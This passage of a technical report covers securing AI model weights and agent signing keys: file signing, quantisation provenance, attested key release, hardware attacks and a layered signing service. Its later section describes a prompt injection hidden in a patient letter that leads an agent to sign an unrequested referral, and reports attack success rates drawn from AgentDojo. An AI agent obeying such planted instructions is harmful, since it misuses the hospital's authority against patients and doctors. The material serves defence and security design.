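Signing only the weights leaves other ways to change what a model does. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point to attacks that leave the weights untouched and hide a backdoor in the chat template, the file that arranges a user's messages before the model reads them. Custom code in a model repository is riskier still because, if the user allows it, it runs during loading with the same privileges as any other local program. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined around 45,000 repositories that contain such code.

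The manifest should list the code as well as the model, and the machine should reject any file that isn't listed. Otherwise an attacker can leave every signed file intact and add a new one. Verification tools also let users exclude files from the check. IBM's instructions for its Granite models exclude two version-control items. This is sensible, but an auditor should read any exclusion list because the files on it can change unnoticed.

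Signing each file separately is not enough because, as Red Hat notes, people could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together, such as version 11 of the weights with version 9 of the tokenizer.

Some parts of the system are created after the developer signs. The French hospital might train an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the weights, and each hospital will write its own system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request. The hospital can sign a second manifest listing the adapter, the prompt and the hash of the developer's manifest, and its machines can require both signatures. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and ranks it second of three maturity levels, above basic file integrity and below automatic rules about a model's origin and properties. Since an adapter can undo safety training, the developer may want to approve adapters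 too.

Compression causes a harder problem. Many operators run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. If the Polish hospital reduces each weight from 16 bits to about 4, it gets a file of a little over 100 GB whose hash is not in any manifest.

Liu and Tsai looked for a way to link such copies to their originals. From Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 in scope recorded enough about how the publisher made the file for someone else to reproduce it exactly. In a trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary x86 processors after supplying two missing details: the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. They still needed the publisher's calibration file, which guides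 the compression. When they recomputed one from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

Liu and Tsai show that tolerating small differences in the weights is unsafe. They edited a model's weights for a single word, keeping each change too small for their statistical tests to distinguish from harmless rounding. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Whoever makes a quantised copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made the copy, not that it came from the original weights. The simplest solution for the hospitals is to have the developer make the quantised version and sign it as well as the original.

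### Long-lived keys or a public log

OMS works with a long-lived key or with a certificate that expires soon after signing. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the open-source tool that implements the format, explains how to sign with an HSM through PKCS #11, the interface described in the previous section. The HSM's key must use one of three elliptic curves, so this version can't make ML-DSA signatures with it. The documentation's sample command for creating an ordinary key file uses a 256-bit curve, the size Valsorda thinks is probably broken or badly weakened. A developer using this version should choose a larger curve and expect to replace it.

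With the short-lived method, the signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate for a new key, the signer signs with it, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. Nobody has to guard a signing key for years, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. One login also replaces the 2-of-5 approval, unless the developer requires a quorum to use the account.

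A transparency log is a public list that anyone can read and that its operator can extend but not secretly rewrite. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains. With eight entries, the proof that entry 3 is in the log consists of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. A machine combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result matches the published root. With a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, the old entries no longer produce the earlier root, so anyone who kept that root can detect the change.

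A log lets the real signer discover that a thief has signed a model, though it doesn't prevent the signing. This works only if somebody watches the log, and Sigstore tells signers to monitor it for their own identity. The machines must also refuse to run any model that isn't in the log, or the thief will leave it out.

An HSM key suits the running example better, because several people must approve each release and the hospitals may not want to depend on an outside login service. But Sigstore's documentation describes logging only for signatures made through its certificate service. The developer should therefore run its own log of manifest hashes and let the hospitals read it, so they can spot an unexpected twelfth signature without waiting for the developer to check the HSM's records.

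### Requiring a signed evaluation

So far the developer has signed one kind of statement, that these are the files it released, which CoSAI calls an integrity claim. A provenance claim covers how the model was made and from what, and a property claim covers something about the finished model, such as its score on a test. Each claim comes from a named signer. Recipients decide which signers to believe, and can stop trusting one who turns out to have lied. CoSAI advises recipients to check the signer against their own deployment policy first, then the model's integrity, then any further claims. CoSAI's paper is advice, not a formal standard.

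Several claims together can encode a release rule. If *m* is the hash of the manifest, a hospital machine could load the model only when all of these hold:

- The developer has signed *m* as version *v*, and *v* is at least the current minimum.
- An approved evaluator has signed a statement that *m* passed a named set of tests on a named type of hardware.
- The hospital has signed *m* for use on its own machines.

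These signers can't stand in for one another as the holders in a quorum can, so the evaluator has a veto. An evaluator that loses its key or goes out of business would block every new release, so the policy should name a backup evaluator. A regulator could sign each model itself, but signing certificates for the evaluators it accepts would be less work.

The evaluator has to sign the hash of the files it tested, and it should compute that hash itself. If it only sent questions to the developer's servers, it can't know which files produced the answers. Anthropic's prototype FlashProve may eventually help. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*, it proves which model gave a response without revealing the weights, but needs up to 95 times more GPU processing. For now, the evaluator should run the files on its own machines or rely on attestation.

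An evaluator's signed statement should name the hardware used for testing, because the same model file can behave differently on different chips. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that stayed harmless on an NVIDIA GPU but, with identical weights, ran a command on the computer when loaded on Apple Silicon. The attack exploited tiny differences in how the two chips do arithmetic, so an evaluator who tested only on NVIDIA hardware could have signed a statement in good faith that the model passed.

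Existing software can enforce rules of this kind. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows a cluster rejecting a signed model because of the licence given in the model's list of components. A cluster could check a test result in a similar way. OMS does not yet support custom fields in the manifest, so for now the evaluator's claim has to be a separate signed file.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a longer chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the data. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards, and which carries no IETF endorsement. According to its notice,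 the draft should be cited only as "work in progress". The March version expired on 2 October.

Liu and Tsai point out that the proposal doesn't require the calibration file used in quantisation, or describe the software build well enough for someone else to recreate it. A signed record can also be wrong. In Sharif's sample record for training data, a screening for poisoned documents flagged none. The signature would prove that the issuer reported this result, but not that the screening caught every poisoned document.

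### How widely developers sign models in 2026

Signing works today, but adoption is patchy. Among the hubs that distribute models, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue has gone furthest. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Kaggle hub automatically signed each model at upload, using the uploader's identity.

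Hugging Face matters more for overall adoption because it hosts about 2.1 million models, by Siddiq and colleagues' count. The developer of *modelvet*, a tool for checking downloads, calls signing "essentially unadopted" there. This is one developer's remark rather than a survey result, but it is consistent with a 2025 comparison of hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures, which were scans for malware, unsafe files and leaked secrets. Scans can catch known kinds of attack, but they don't show whether a file is the one its developer released.

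Laboratories that never distribute their weights have no reason to publish signatures, so outsiders can't tell from these catalogues whether they sign models internally.

Customers also have to check the signature themselves, because the "Signed" badge on NGC doesn't stop a machine from loading an altered copy. Under NVIDIA's instructions, they download the certificate from NGC too, so someone who controlled that site could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. It is safer to store the certificate on the machine in advance and compare its hash with one obtained some other way, as the hospitals did with the root key.

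### How signing fails

A common mistake is for software to accept a model because it has the right name, such as "referral-model", or any valid signature, without checking who signed it. Accepting any valid signature is especially risky with Sigstore, because anyone with an ordinary Google or GitHub account can make one. IBM's instructions avoid this by specifying the exact account and login service to expect. An auditor can test for the problem by signing a harmless model with a personal account and seeing whether a hospital machine loads it.

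Old releases are harder to block because their signatures stay valid. If version 11 fixes a flaw in version 10, an attacker can reinstall version 10, and it will still pass every check on the files and the signer. The verification commands in Sigstore's documentation specify who should have signed, but not a minimum version.

Rollback protection prevents a machine from going back to an older signed version. The developer includes a version number in the signed statement, and each machine stores the highest number it has accepted in a counter that can only go up. After installing version 11, the machine refuses version 10. If version 11 turns out to be worse, the developer can sign the old weights again as version 12. The counter should be in a security chip, because restoring an old backup would reset a counter kept in an ordinary file. An auditor can test the protection by trying to install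 an older signed release.

A counter doesn't protect a machine that never receives version 11 because someone is blocking its updates. To address this, the developer can sign a short statement of the current version every day, using a separate online key that must be able to sign only these statements. Each statement expires after a week, and a machine whose latest statement has expired stops loading models. However, any interruption lasting more than a week will also stop the hospitals from reloading the model.

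Developers can sign a harmful model in good faith. If someone sabotages the training data, the key holders may unknowingly approve the resulting model, and every machine will accept it. Google's claim that users can trust a signed model assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems. Liu and Tsai describe another way this can happen, where an attacker prepares a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone else quantises it in good faith.

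A signature proves who approved a file, not how the model behaves. CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That can't be right, because if a signed model turned out to be faulty, the signature would be good evidence that the developer released it. People have to discover faults through tests or from the model's behaviour in use. They can then use the hash in the manifest to identify which of the 150 machines are running the faulty version.

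The hospital can also defeat the check, because the check runs on the hospital's own machines. An administrator can edit the start-up script to skip it, or replace the developer's root key. Signing the code as well makes this harder, because the machine's firmware then checks the operating system before starting it, and the operating system checks the program that loads the model. But a machine's owner can usually switch these checks off. An auditor might find a model running with no record of a check, or find that a deliberately altered test file loads, but a hospital that wanted to cheat could restore the check before the auditor arrived.

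Signing protects a cooperative hospital from outsiders and from its own mistakes. The developer can restrain an uncooperative hospital only by controlling the key that decrypts the weights. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open format that ties weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

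## Releasing model weights only to approved machines

A hospital can skip a check that runs on its own machines, so the developer runs one that the hospital can't skip. The developer sends out encrypted weights and withholds the decryption key until a machine passes attestation. Each time a machine starts, a service called a key broker checks the attestation result and releases the key if the machine passes. The hospital can then use the model without ever holding a readable copy, as long as the hardware works as its makers intend.

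The developer needs trusted hardware for this because nobody can yet run a large model on encrypted data at a useful speed. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a private AI service built from commercially available chips, cites one attempt that produces about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-token referral letter would take about 42 minutes.

### The exchange, message by message

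NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events for a model that runs on a customer's hardware. It belongs to a 2026 reference architecture, a blueprint that other firms can build from. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE big enough to hold a whole operating system. For machine 17 at the French hospital, the exchange might go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the 400 GB of weights with a data key from its HSM. It encrypts each of the 20 files separately, because AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can take only about 64 GB in a single message.
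2. The developer builds and signs a guest image, which contains the operating system and the serving program (the software that loads the model and answers requests). It also writes a release policy, which lists the image's expected hash, the acceptable firmware versions and GPU settings, and the identities of the hospital's 50 machines. Three of the five holders sign the policy.
3. The hospital's staff set up machine 17, switch its GPUs into confidential-computing mode and start the developer's image in a CVM. The weights are on the disk, still encrypted.
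4. The CVM generates a new key pair and asks for the weights key. The verifier replies with a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once.
5. The CVM asks the processor for signed evidence covering the loaded software, the nonce and the new public key. It also collects a signed report from each GPU.
6. The verifier checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the contents with the reference values in the policy.
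7. The key broker confirms that the request comes from the French hospital and that the evidence passed. The HSM unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the CVM's public key, so the broker's own server never sees it.
8. The CVM recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. The serving program then starts accepting requests.

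The evidence describes the software with a running hash called a measurement. The hardware keeps this hash in a register that starts at zero. As each component loads, the hardware replaces the register's value *r* with H(*r*, component), where H is a hash function. After three components, the register holds H(H(H(0, firmware), kernel), serving program). Software can add to this chain but can't set the register to a value of its choice, so a malicious component can't erase the record that it loaded.

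The public key in step 5 is as important as the nonce because it stops a server from using another machine's evidence to obtain the data key. Suppose the hospital sets up an ordinary server that forwards the nonce to an honest CVM and returns the CVM's evidence as its own. The evidence is genuine, so it passes the check. But the HSM encrypts the data key with the public key in that evidence, and only the CVM has the matching private key, so the server can't decrypt it. In *OpenPcc*, the signed report contains a hash of the nonce and public key together, which the recipient recomputes to check that nobody has swapped the key.

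Each of the other checks also blocks a particular way of getting at the weights:

| Check | What the hospital, or an intruder there, could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The nonce is fresh | Replay evidence recorded before someone altered the software |
| The guest measurement matches | Run a modified image that copies the weights to a disk |
| The firmware is an approved version | Reinstall old firmware with a known hole |
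| Debugging is off | Read the weights from memory with a debugger |
| The GPUs are in the approved state | Read the weights from unprotected GPU memory |
| The chip's certificates are still valid | Use a chip whose signing key has leaked |
| The requester and the chip are on the list | Use a genuine machine that belongs to someone else |

The verifier relies partly on the CPU's evidence to check the GPUs. A GPU's report proves only that a genuine chip in the right mode exists somewhere, so the measured software in the CVM has to confirm that it is using that chip. Anyone who can forge the CPU's evidence can pair it with a real report from a GPU that never receives the weights.

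The policy also has to be strict about security updates. OpenPcc's client accepts processors whose security status is "OutOfDate", meaning their owner hasn't installed the latest fixes. That may be reasonable for a research prototype, since fixes often arrive late. A developer with valuable weights should set a deadline for each update and refuse machines that miss it.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to fail closed by withholding the key whenever the evidence, reference values or policy don't match. The system must also log every attestation and key release without recording prompts, weights or keys. An auditor can test this by requesting the key with one file in the image changed, with confidential-computing mode turned off on one GPU, and with yesterday's evidence replayed. The broker should refuse all three requests and log each refusal.

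### Where the key service sits

In NVIDIA's setup, the developer loads its keys and policy into an on-premises key management service. If the hospital administers that service, an administrator could edit the policy and release the key to any machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee no longer holds whenever someone other than the model owner hosts the key service and only software rules protect it.

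The key service can run in three places. A cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use, but the model owner then has to trust the provider and its own cloud administrators. Running the service on the model owner's machines avoids this, but the owner has to build it well, secure the connection and verify attestation correctly. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this third option. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key on a restart.

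The running example uses the developer's own dedicated HSMs, which suits a developer that distrusts its customers. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a machine needs to load the weights. That would be impractical for hospitals whose machines restart at night.

Chip makers may also be able to affect whether the weights are released. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to manage their workloads. In this version, the verifier can send evidence about specialised chips to online services run by NVIDIA or Intel. The French hospital could then be unable to restart its model if one of these services had an outage, or if the company or its government refused service. The developer should find out whether the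 verifier can check the evidence locally and, if not, what happens when the service is down.

### Three parties and a program they all have to trust

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 has three roles. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret, the data owner wants to keep the prompts and answers secret, and the service provider runs the machines. The design assumes that none of them trusts the others. In the running example, the hospital is both data owner and service provider. If it rented machines from a cloud company, that company would be the service provider.

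A system can protect the weights without protecting the data, or the reverse. For example, the CVM can keep the weights from the hospital while its serving program sends every prompt to the developer. NVIDIA's architecture is designed to prevent this by dividing control between the model provider and the data owner. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider decides which software may run and when to release the key, but doesn't administer the customer's infrastructure or see its data stores and logs. The data owner decides which data the service receives and what it may keep, but doesn't see the weights or their keys.

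All of them depend on the serving program, which handles both the weights and the patient data in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would therefore let every party audit its source code. The program also must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because its image isn't encrypted and anyone could extract them. Without those secrets, the same generic program can load and serve many different models.

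Auditing the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles the program could add something to it. With a reproducible build, the hospital and the developer each compile the same source and get identical files, so neither has to trust the other's copy. Such builds are still rare. *OpenPcc* compared six designs for private AI services and found that outsiders couldn't rebuild a complete service from any of them. Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute but only part of the source code, while Google and Anthropic publish neither for their services. The comparison uses only public evidence and is meant to show what OpenPcc adds.

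An approved image can still be unsafe. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE points out that an approved program with a function for exporting weights still has that function after attestation. When someone finds a flaw in version 4 of the serving program, the developer must remove that version from the release policy. Otherwise, the hospital could start the old image, pass attestation and use the flaw to read the weights.

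### Bringing the AI chips inside the boundary

CPU makers offered TEEs years before GPU makers did, but large models run mostly on GPUs or other accelerators (chips designed for AI arithmetic). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include accelerators in a TEE-based system.

One option is to use accelerators with their own trusted execution environment (TEE), such as NVIDIA's H100. Ideally, only the accelerator could decrypt the weights, and the CPU would just forward encrypted files. NVIDIA's architecture instead uses a TEE on both the CPU and the GPU. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so the weights' security depends on both processors.

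The other approach is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the CPU. The hardware can allow only the TEE to reach the accelerator, or the designer can treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't fully secure, because the data travel from CPU to accelerator unencrypted. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also puts more software inside the boundary, where any flaw could expose the weights.

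Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's early work on a system for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. Most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. The loader runs only programs signed by an internal build system, which requires several engineers to review the code.

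Anthropic relies on its computing providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. That may be reasonable in a large provider's data centre. It wouldn't work for the hospitals, because each hospital is its own provider and also the party the developer wants to restrict.

### Turning a release policy into a rule

The developer can use the release policy to enforce parts of the licence:

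| Licence term | What the broker checks | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved software | The image's measurement is on the signed list | Flaws that nobody noticed before approval |
| Only this customer | The request has the hospital's credentials and comes from a listed chip | The hospital letting outsiders use the running model |
| Only this site | The chip is one that the developer knows went to this site | Someone moving the machine, because ordinary attestation identifies a chip and not a place |
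| Only until 31 December 2027 | The broker's clock shows an earlier date | A machine that already has the key, unless it has to renew its permission |

Attestation can't show the broker why somebody wants to use the model, but the developer can build some limits on use into the approved software. For example, the serving program could accept only requests to draft referrals, or write a log entry that the hospital can't edit. If the hospital removed this code from its copy, the measurement would change and the machine wouldn't get the key the next time it started. Enforcing these limits is probably the most useful thing that key release adds to a contract.

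Anthropic is considering a stricter rule, under which the trusted loader would run a request only if a safety classifier (a model that looks for harmful requests) had signed it. The classifier could still make mistakes, but the operator couldn't bypass it by editing software outside the loader.

The developer can share control of the policy with another party. In OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, both the developer and a custodian sign the policy, and the custodian runs the key-release service. If a regulator or a hospital association were the custodian, the developer would need its agreement to change the approved software. Anthropic says it is also exploring designs in which outside parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers.

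The broker also has to know in advance which policy applies. Otherwise, an attacker could write a permissive policy, sign it with their own keys and send it with the request. OPAQUE's example avoids this by fixing the hash of the accepted manifest in the broker.

### What is on sale and what is a preview

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses confidential computing in production, but mainly to protect its customers' data. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the encrypted version of the company's Model Vault service went live on 16 September. Cohere's undated *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes it as a beta with separate pricing, but a Cohere director told Kerner that it costs the same as the standard service.

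According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read a customer's prompts or the model's answers. The customer's software checks the attestation before it sends anything, so here the customer decides whether to trust the machine. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the customer's software examines the evidence from AMD machines itself, while Intel's attestation service examines the evidence from Intel machines. Customers who choose Intel must therefore trust Intel's service as well as its chips.

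Kerner couldn't establish whether the hardware check happens once at start-up or on every request, although the director said every answer comes with an attestation report. It is also unclear whether all the code is public, because Cohere's documentation describes the software inside the CVM as open source, but Kerner reported only a plan to release the full serving software. A hospital should ask for the source code and try to reproduce the measurement.

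None of this gives the customer a copy of the model. Cohere's *Supported Models* says the encrypted service runs on infrastructure that Cohere manages. The service would suit a hospital that is willing to send patient data to an outside service but doesn't want its staff to read them. The developer in the running example instead needs to protect its weights from the customer, because they are in the customer's building.

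OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest for that case, but it's still a preview, and its specification hasn't reached version 1.0. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE, in its own tests, ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and separately on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The 91 cases in the public test suite check the software's decisions but no GPU evidence.

In the one result Siddique gives from the public example, the broker released a placeholder key to a request with the approved measurement and refused a request with a different one. This shows that the policy logic works, but the evidence was synthetic, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use. The manifest can also link to the OpenSSF signatures described earlier, so that the file a machine unlocks is one the publisher signed.

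NVIDIA's reference architecture is further along, because the chips and much of the software already exist. Its listed partners include Red Hat, Intel, Fortanix, OPAQUE, Dell and HPE. But it is a blueprint, so the buyer has to find out which parts a supplier has connected and tested.

There is no clear public example yet of a frontier laboratory sending its weights to machines run by customers and releasing the key only after attestation. The closest arrangement is a few days old, and *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) covers Amazon's announcement of it on 2 December. *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that the arrangement includes OpenAI's models, and that customers will use them in their own data centres through Amazon's Bedrock service.

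This brings frontier models into buildings that the laboratories don't own, but location doesn't show who can read the weights. Amazon could protect the weights with attested key release, with its own staff and locked equipment, or with both. A customer or regulator who wants to rely on the arrangement should ask who administers the machines, who holds the key to the weights and what evidence a machine must provide to get that key.

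### How much slower protected models run

*OpenPcc* provides the most detailed measurements here. Its tests ran Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on one server with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. The researchers compared the service with CPU and GPU protection turned on and off, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. They measured each combination 50 times after a warm-up.

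Protection increased the wait for the first token by a median of 6.73%, and by less than 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations. The increase was 28.9% for a single short prompt, because the GPU had little work to do and fixed delays made up more of the total wait. After the first token, the model generated text a median of 3.78% more slowly.

A full attestation took about 2 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. This delay hardly matters for releasing weights, since loading the hospital's model takes minutes. It matters more for a service whose customers check the hardware before sending data, unless they reuse the result. If a customer sends *N* requests before checking again, attestation adds an average of about 2,032/*N* + 1.5 milliseconds to each request. That is about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and less than 4 for 1,000.

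These measurements come from OpenPcc's own developers, so they aren't an independent test of the system, though they do cover other companies' chips. They also don't show how much overhead the hospitals would face. Llama-3 8B takes up about 16 GB and fits on one GPU, but a 400 GB model needs at least six 80 GB H100s that constantly exchange data, and OpenPcc didn't test protected links between GPUs.

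NVIDIA's newer hardware protects those links. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections between them, and calls it the first rack to offer confidential computing across all these parts. The article compares the rack's speed with the previous generation's but doesn't report how much the encryption slows it down. Buyers would need to run the same model with confidential computing on and off before estimating how many machines they need.

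Setting up the protection may be a bigger obstacle than speed. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. In it, 18% of organisations said they used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. Checking attestation caused problems for 84%, and 75% lacked staff with the right skills.

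### What someone can do with the case open

Physical attacks are the most serious threat to this scheme, because the hospital has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD servers. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain secret keys from protected memory, including keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation evidence. They also showed that these keys could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. A few weeks earlier, a team from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University had defeated the memory protection of older Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost about $50.

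Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to resist physical attacks. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk in its service.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a single leaked file because its holder can forge evidence for a machine that doesn't exist, with the right measurement, a fresh nonce and a public key whose private half is on an ordinary computer. This evidence could pass every check in the earlier table. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature cannot show whether the key behind it is still where it belongs. The broker would send the weights key to the thief, and the log would show a normal release.

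The broker accepts only the 150 listed processors, so a thief can't just buy another genuine Intel processor, attack it at home and use its key. The thief has to get at one of the listed ones. The developer can also ask for sealed cases, cameras and inspections, and compare the number of key releases with the number of restarts the hospitals report. These measures don't stop a determined hospital, but they make the theft riskier.

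For now, attested key release seems strong against remote attackers and ordinary administrators, but weak against an owner willing to take a server apart. A developer might accept that risk for three hospitals under contract if theft of the model would be a serious but bearable loss, but it shouldn't if the theft could endanger many people. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's SL4 and SL5 already require TEEs with protection against physical attacks.

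### What the SL5 draft requires of AI chips

The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 describes the chips that would be good enough against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer, listens to the connections between chips or attacks the hardware itself. Their main requirements are:

| Feature | What the accelerator has to do |
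|---|---|
| Built-in identity | Prove who it is with a key that the manufacturer put into the hardware |
| Key storage | Keep its keys where the host can't read them |
| Attestation | Sign a record of its start-up and firmware that others can verify without trusting the host |
| Memory isolation | Decide for itself which memory the host can read |
| Encrypted links | Authenticate other accelerators and encrypt everything sent between them |
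| Code checks | Accept only signed firmware and run only signed programs |
| Tamper protection | Protect the cores and memory where data are readable |

The draft identifies three main gaps in current products. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU. A compromised CPU can therefore expose weights on an uncompromised GPU, and TEE.fail showed that this risk is realistic. The draft calls for the accelerator to enforce both protections itself. The next gap is that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

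Checking each program's signature doesn't prevent composition attacks, in which an attacker combines approved operations to do something that nobody approved. Suppose one signed operation copies a block of numbers to a working area and another sends the contents of the working area out as an answer. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could run the first on the weights and then the second, and repeat this until it had the whole model.

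Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order and the CPU doesn't have to be trusted. The other is for the developer to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. The second approach doesn't require help from a chip maker, but it makes the software harder to build and change.

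The draft also proposes using hardware at the boundary of the protected area to cap how much data can leave, which would limit the damage if a leak gets past these checks. If the referral system could send out only 100 MB a day, extracting 400 GB through it would take about 11 years. The cap works only while the model is much larger than its useful output. It also has to be outside the attacker's control, so it could stop a remote intruder or the AI agent at the French hospital, but not the hospital's own staff if they can rewire the network.

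An AI laboratory can't add most of these features after buying the chips. Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to require them in purchase contracts and to talk to manufacturers while the chips are still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

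## Letting AI agents use a signing key

Attested key release protects the weights, but it doesn't affect the requests the running model sends to other software. At the French hospital, someone who takes over the referral agent can't copy the signing key out of the HSM, but if they can get any signature they want through the agent, they have little need to copy the key.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a doctor asks the agent to refer Mrs Laurent to a heart specialist. The agent opens her record, which includes a letter from another clinic. Someone has hidden an instruction in the letter for AI systems to also refer the patient for an expensive private scan. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction, writes a second referral and sends its hash to the HSM. The session is valid and the HSM can't read the referral from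 its 32-byte hash, so it signs. The private clinic receives a referral that no doctor requested, with the hospital's genuine signature on it.

The computer scientist Norm Hardy named this the "confused deputy" problem in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for someone who lacks that authority, as the HSM does in the hospital. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, which had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the company's billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file.

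Nothing in the signing request shows what the doctor asked for, so a better HSM wouldn't help. The hospital has to send the doctor's instructions to the software that decides whether to sign, through a channel the agent can't alter.

Moving the key into hardware is still worthwhile. Sambrook and Sovio cite a case from early 2026 in which a prompt injection sent by email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. With an HSM, an attacker can get signatures only while controlling the agent, and the hospital can cut off the agent's access to the key.

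### Five layers in front of the key

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, built a signing service that sits between the agent and the key. Applied to the hospital, its five layers work like this:

1. **Identity.** The hospital registers the agent and lists the tools it may call. An unregistered program can't open a session.
2. **Session.** For each request from the doctor, the agent gets an encrypted token that contains the doctor's exact words, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures. The service fixes the words before the agent reads anything else.
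3. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary software checks the tool, the quota and, if the doctor already has the finished document, its hash. A trusted program registers that hash before the agent starts, and the agent has no command for changing it. The service rejects any other document in less than a millisecond.
4. **Judgement.** A second AI model compares the doctor's words with a short description of the action, and can block it. If nobody committed a hash in advance, or if the agent has fetched a web page, a person must also approve. The service treats no answer as a refusal.
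5. **Hardware.** Only a request that has passed all these checks reaches the key.

The committed hash is the strictest of these checks because it fixes the exact result before anyone can mislead the agent. The operator can do the same for payments by committing to the amount and recipient before the agent opens the invoice.

A hash works for a letter that the doctor has written and the agent only sends. But the agent writes most referrals itself after reading the record, so nobody can compute their hashes in advance. The doctor then has to read the draft and approve that exact version. By then the agent has already read the planted line, and the hospital depends on the doctor noticing its effect on the draft.

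The hospital would also need to change the rule about outside material. The prototype requires human approval after the agent fetches a web page, but it treats local files as trusted, on the assumption that the operator controls what is in the folder. Patient records contain many letters from outside the hospital. The service should label these as outside material too, and keep that label on anything the agent copies from them into a new file.

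### What the experiment measured

Sambrook and Sovio took their attack wording from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined three ordinary signing tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios, and ran each one four times on three models. Of these 144 attacks, 18.1% succeeded without the added checks. None succeeded with all five layers in place, with a 95% confidence interval that goes up to 2.6%.

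The 18.1% combines two different baselines:

| Attack | Where the key was in the baseline | Successes in the baseline | Successes with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | Behind the HSM interface | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign another document before starting the task | Behind the HSM interface | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | In an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

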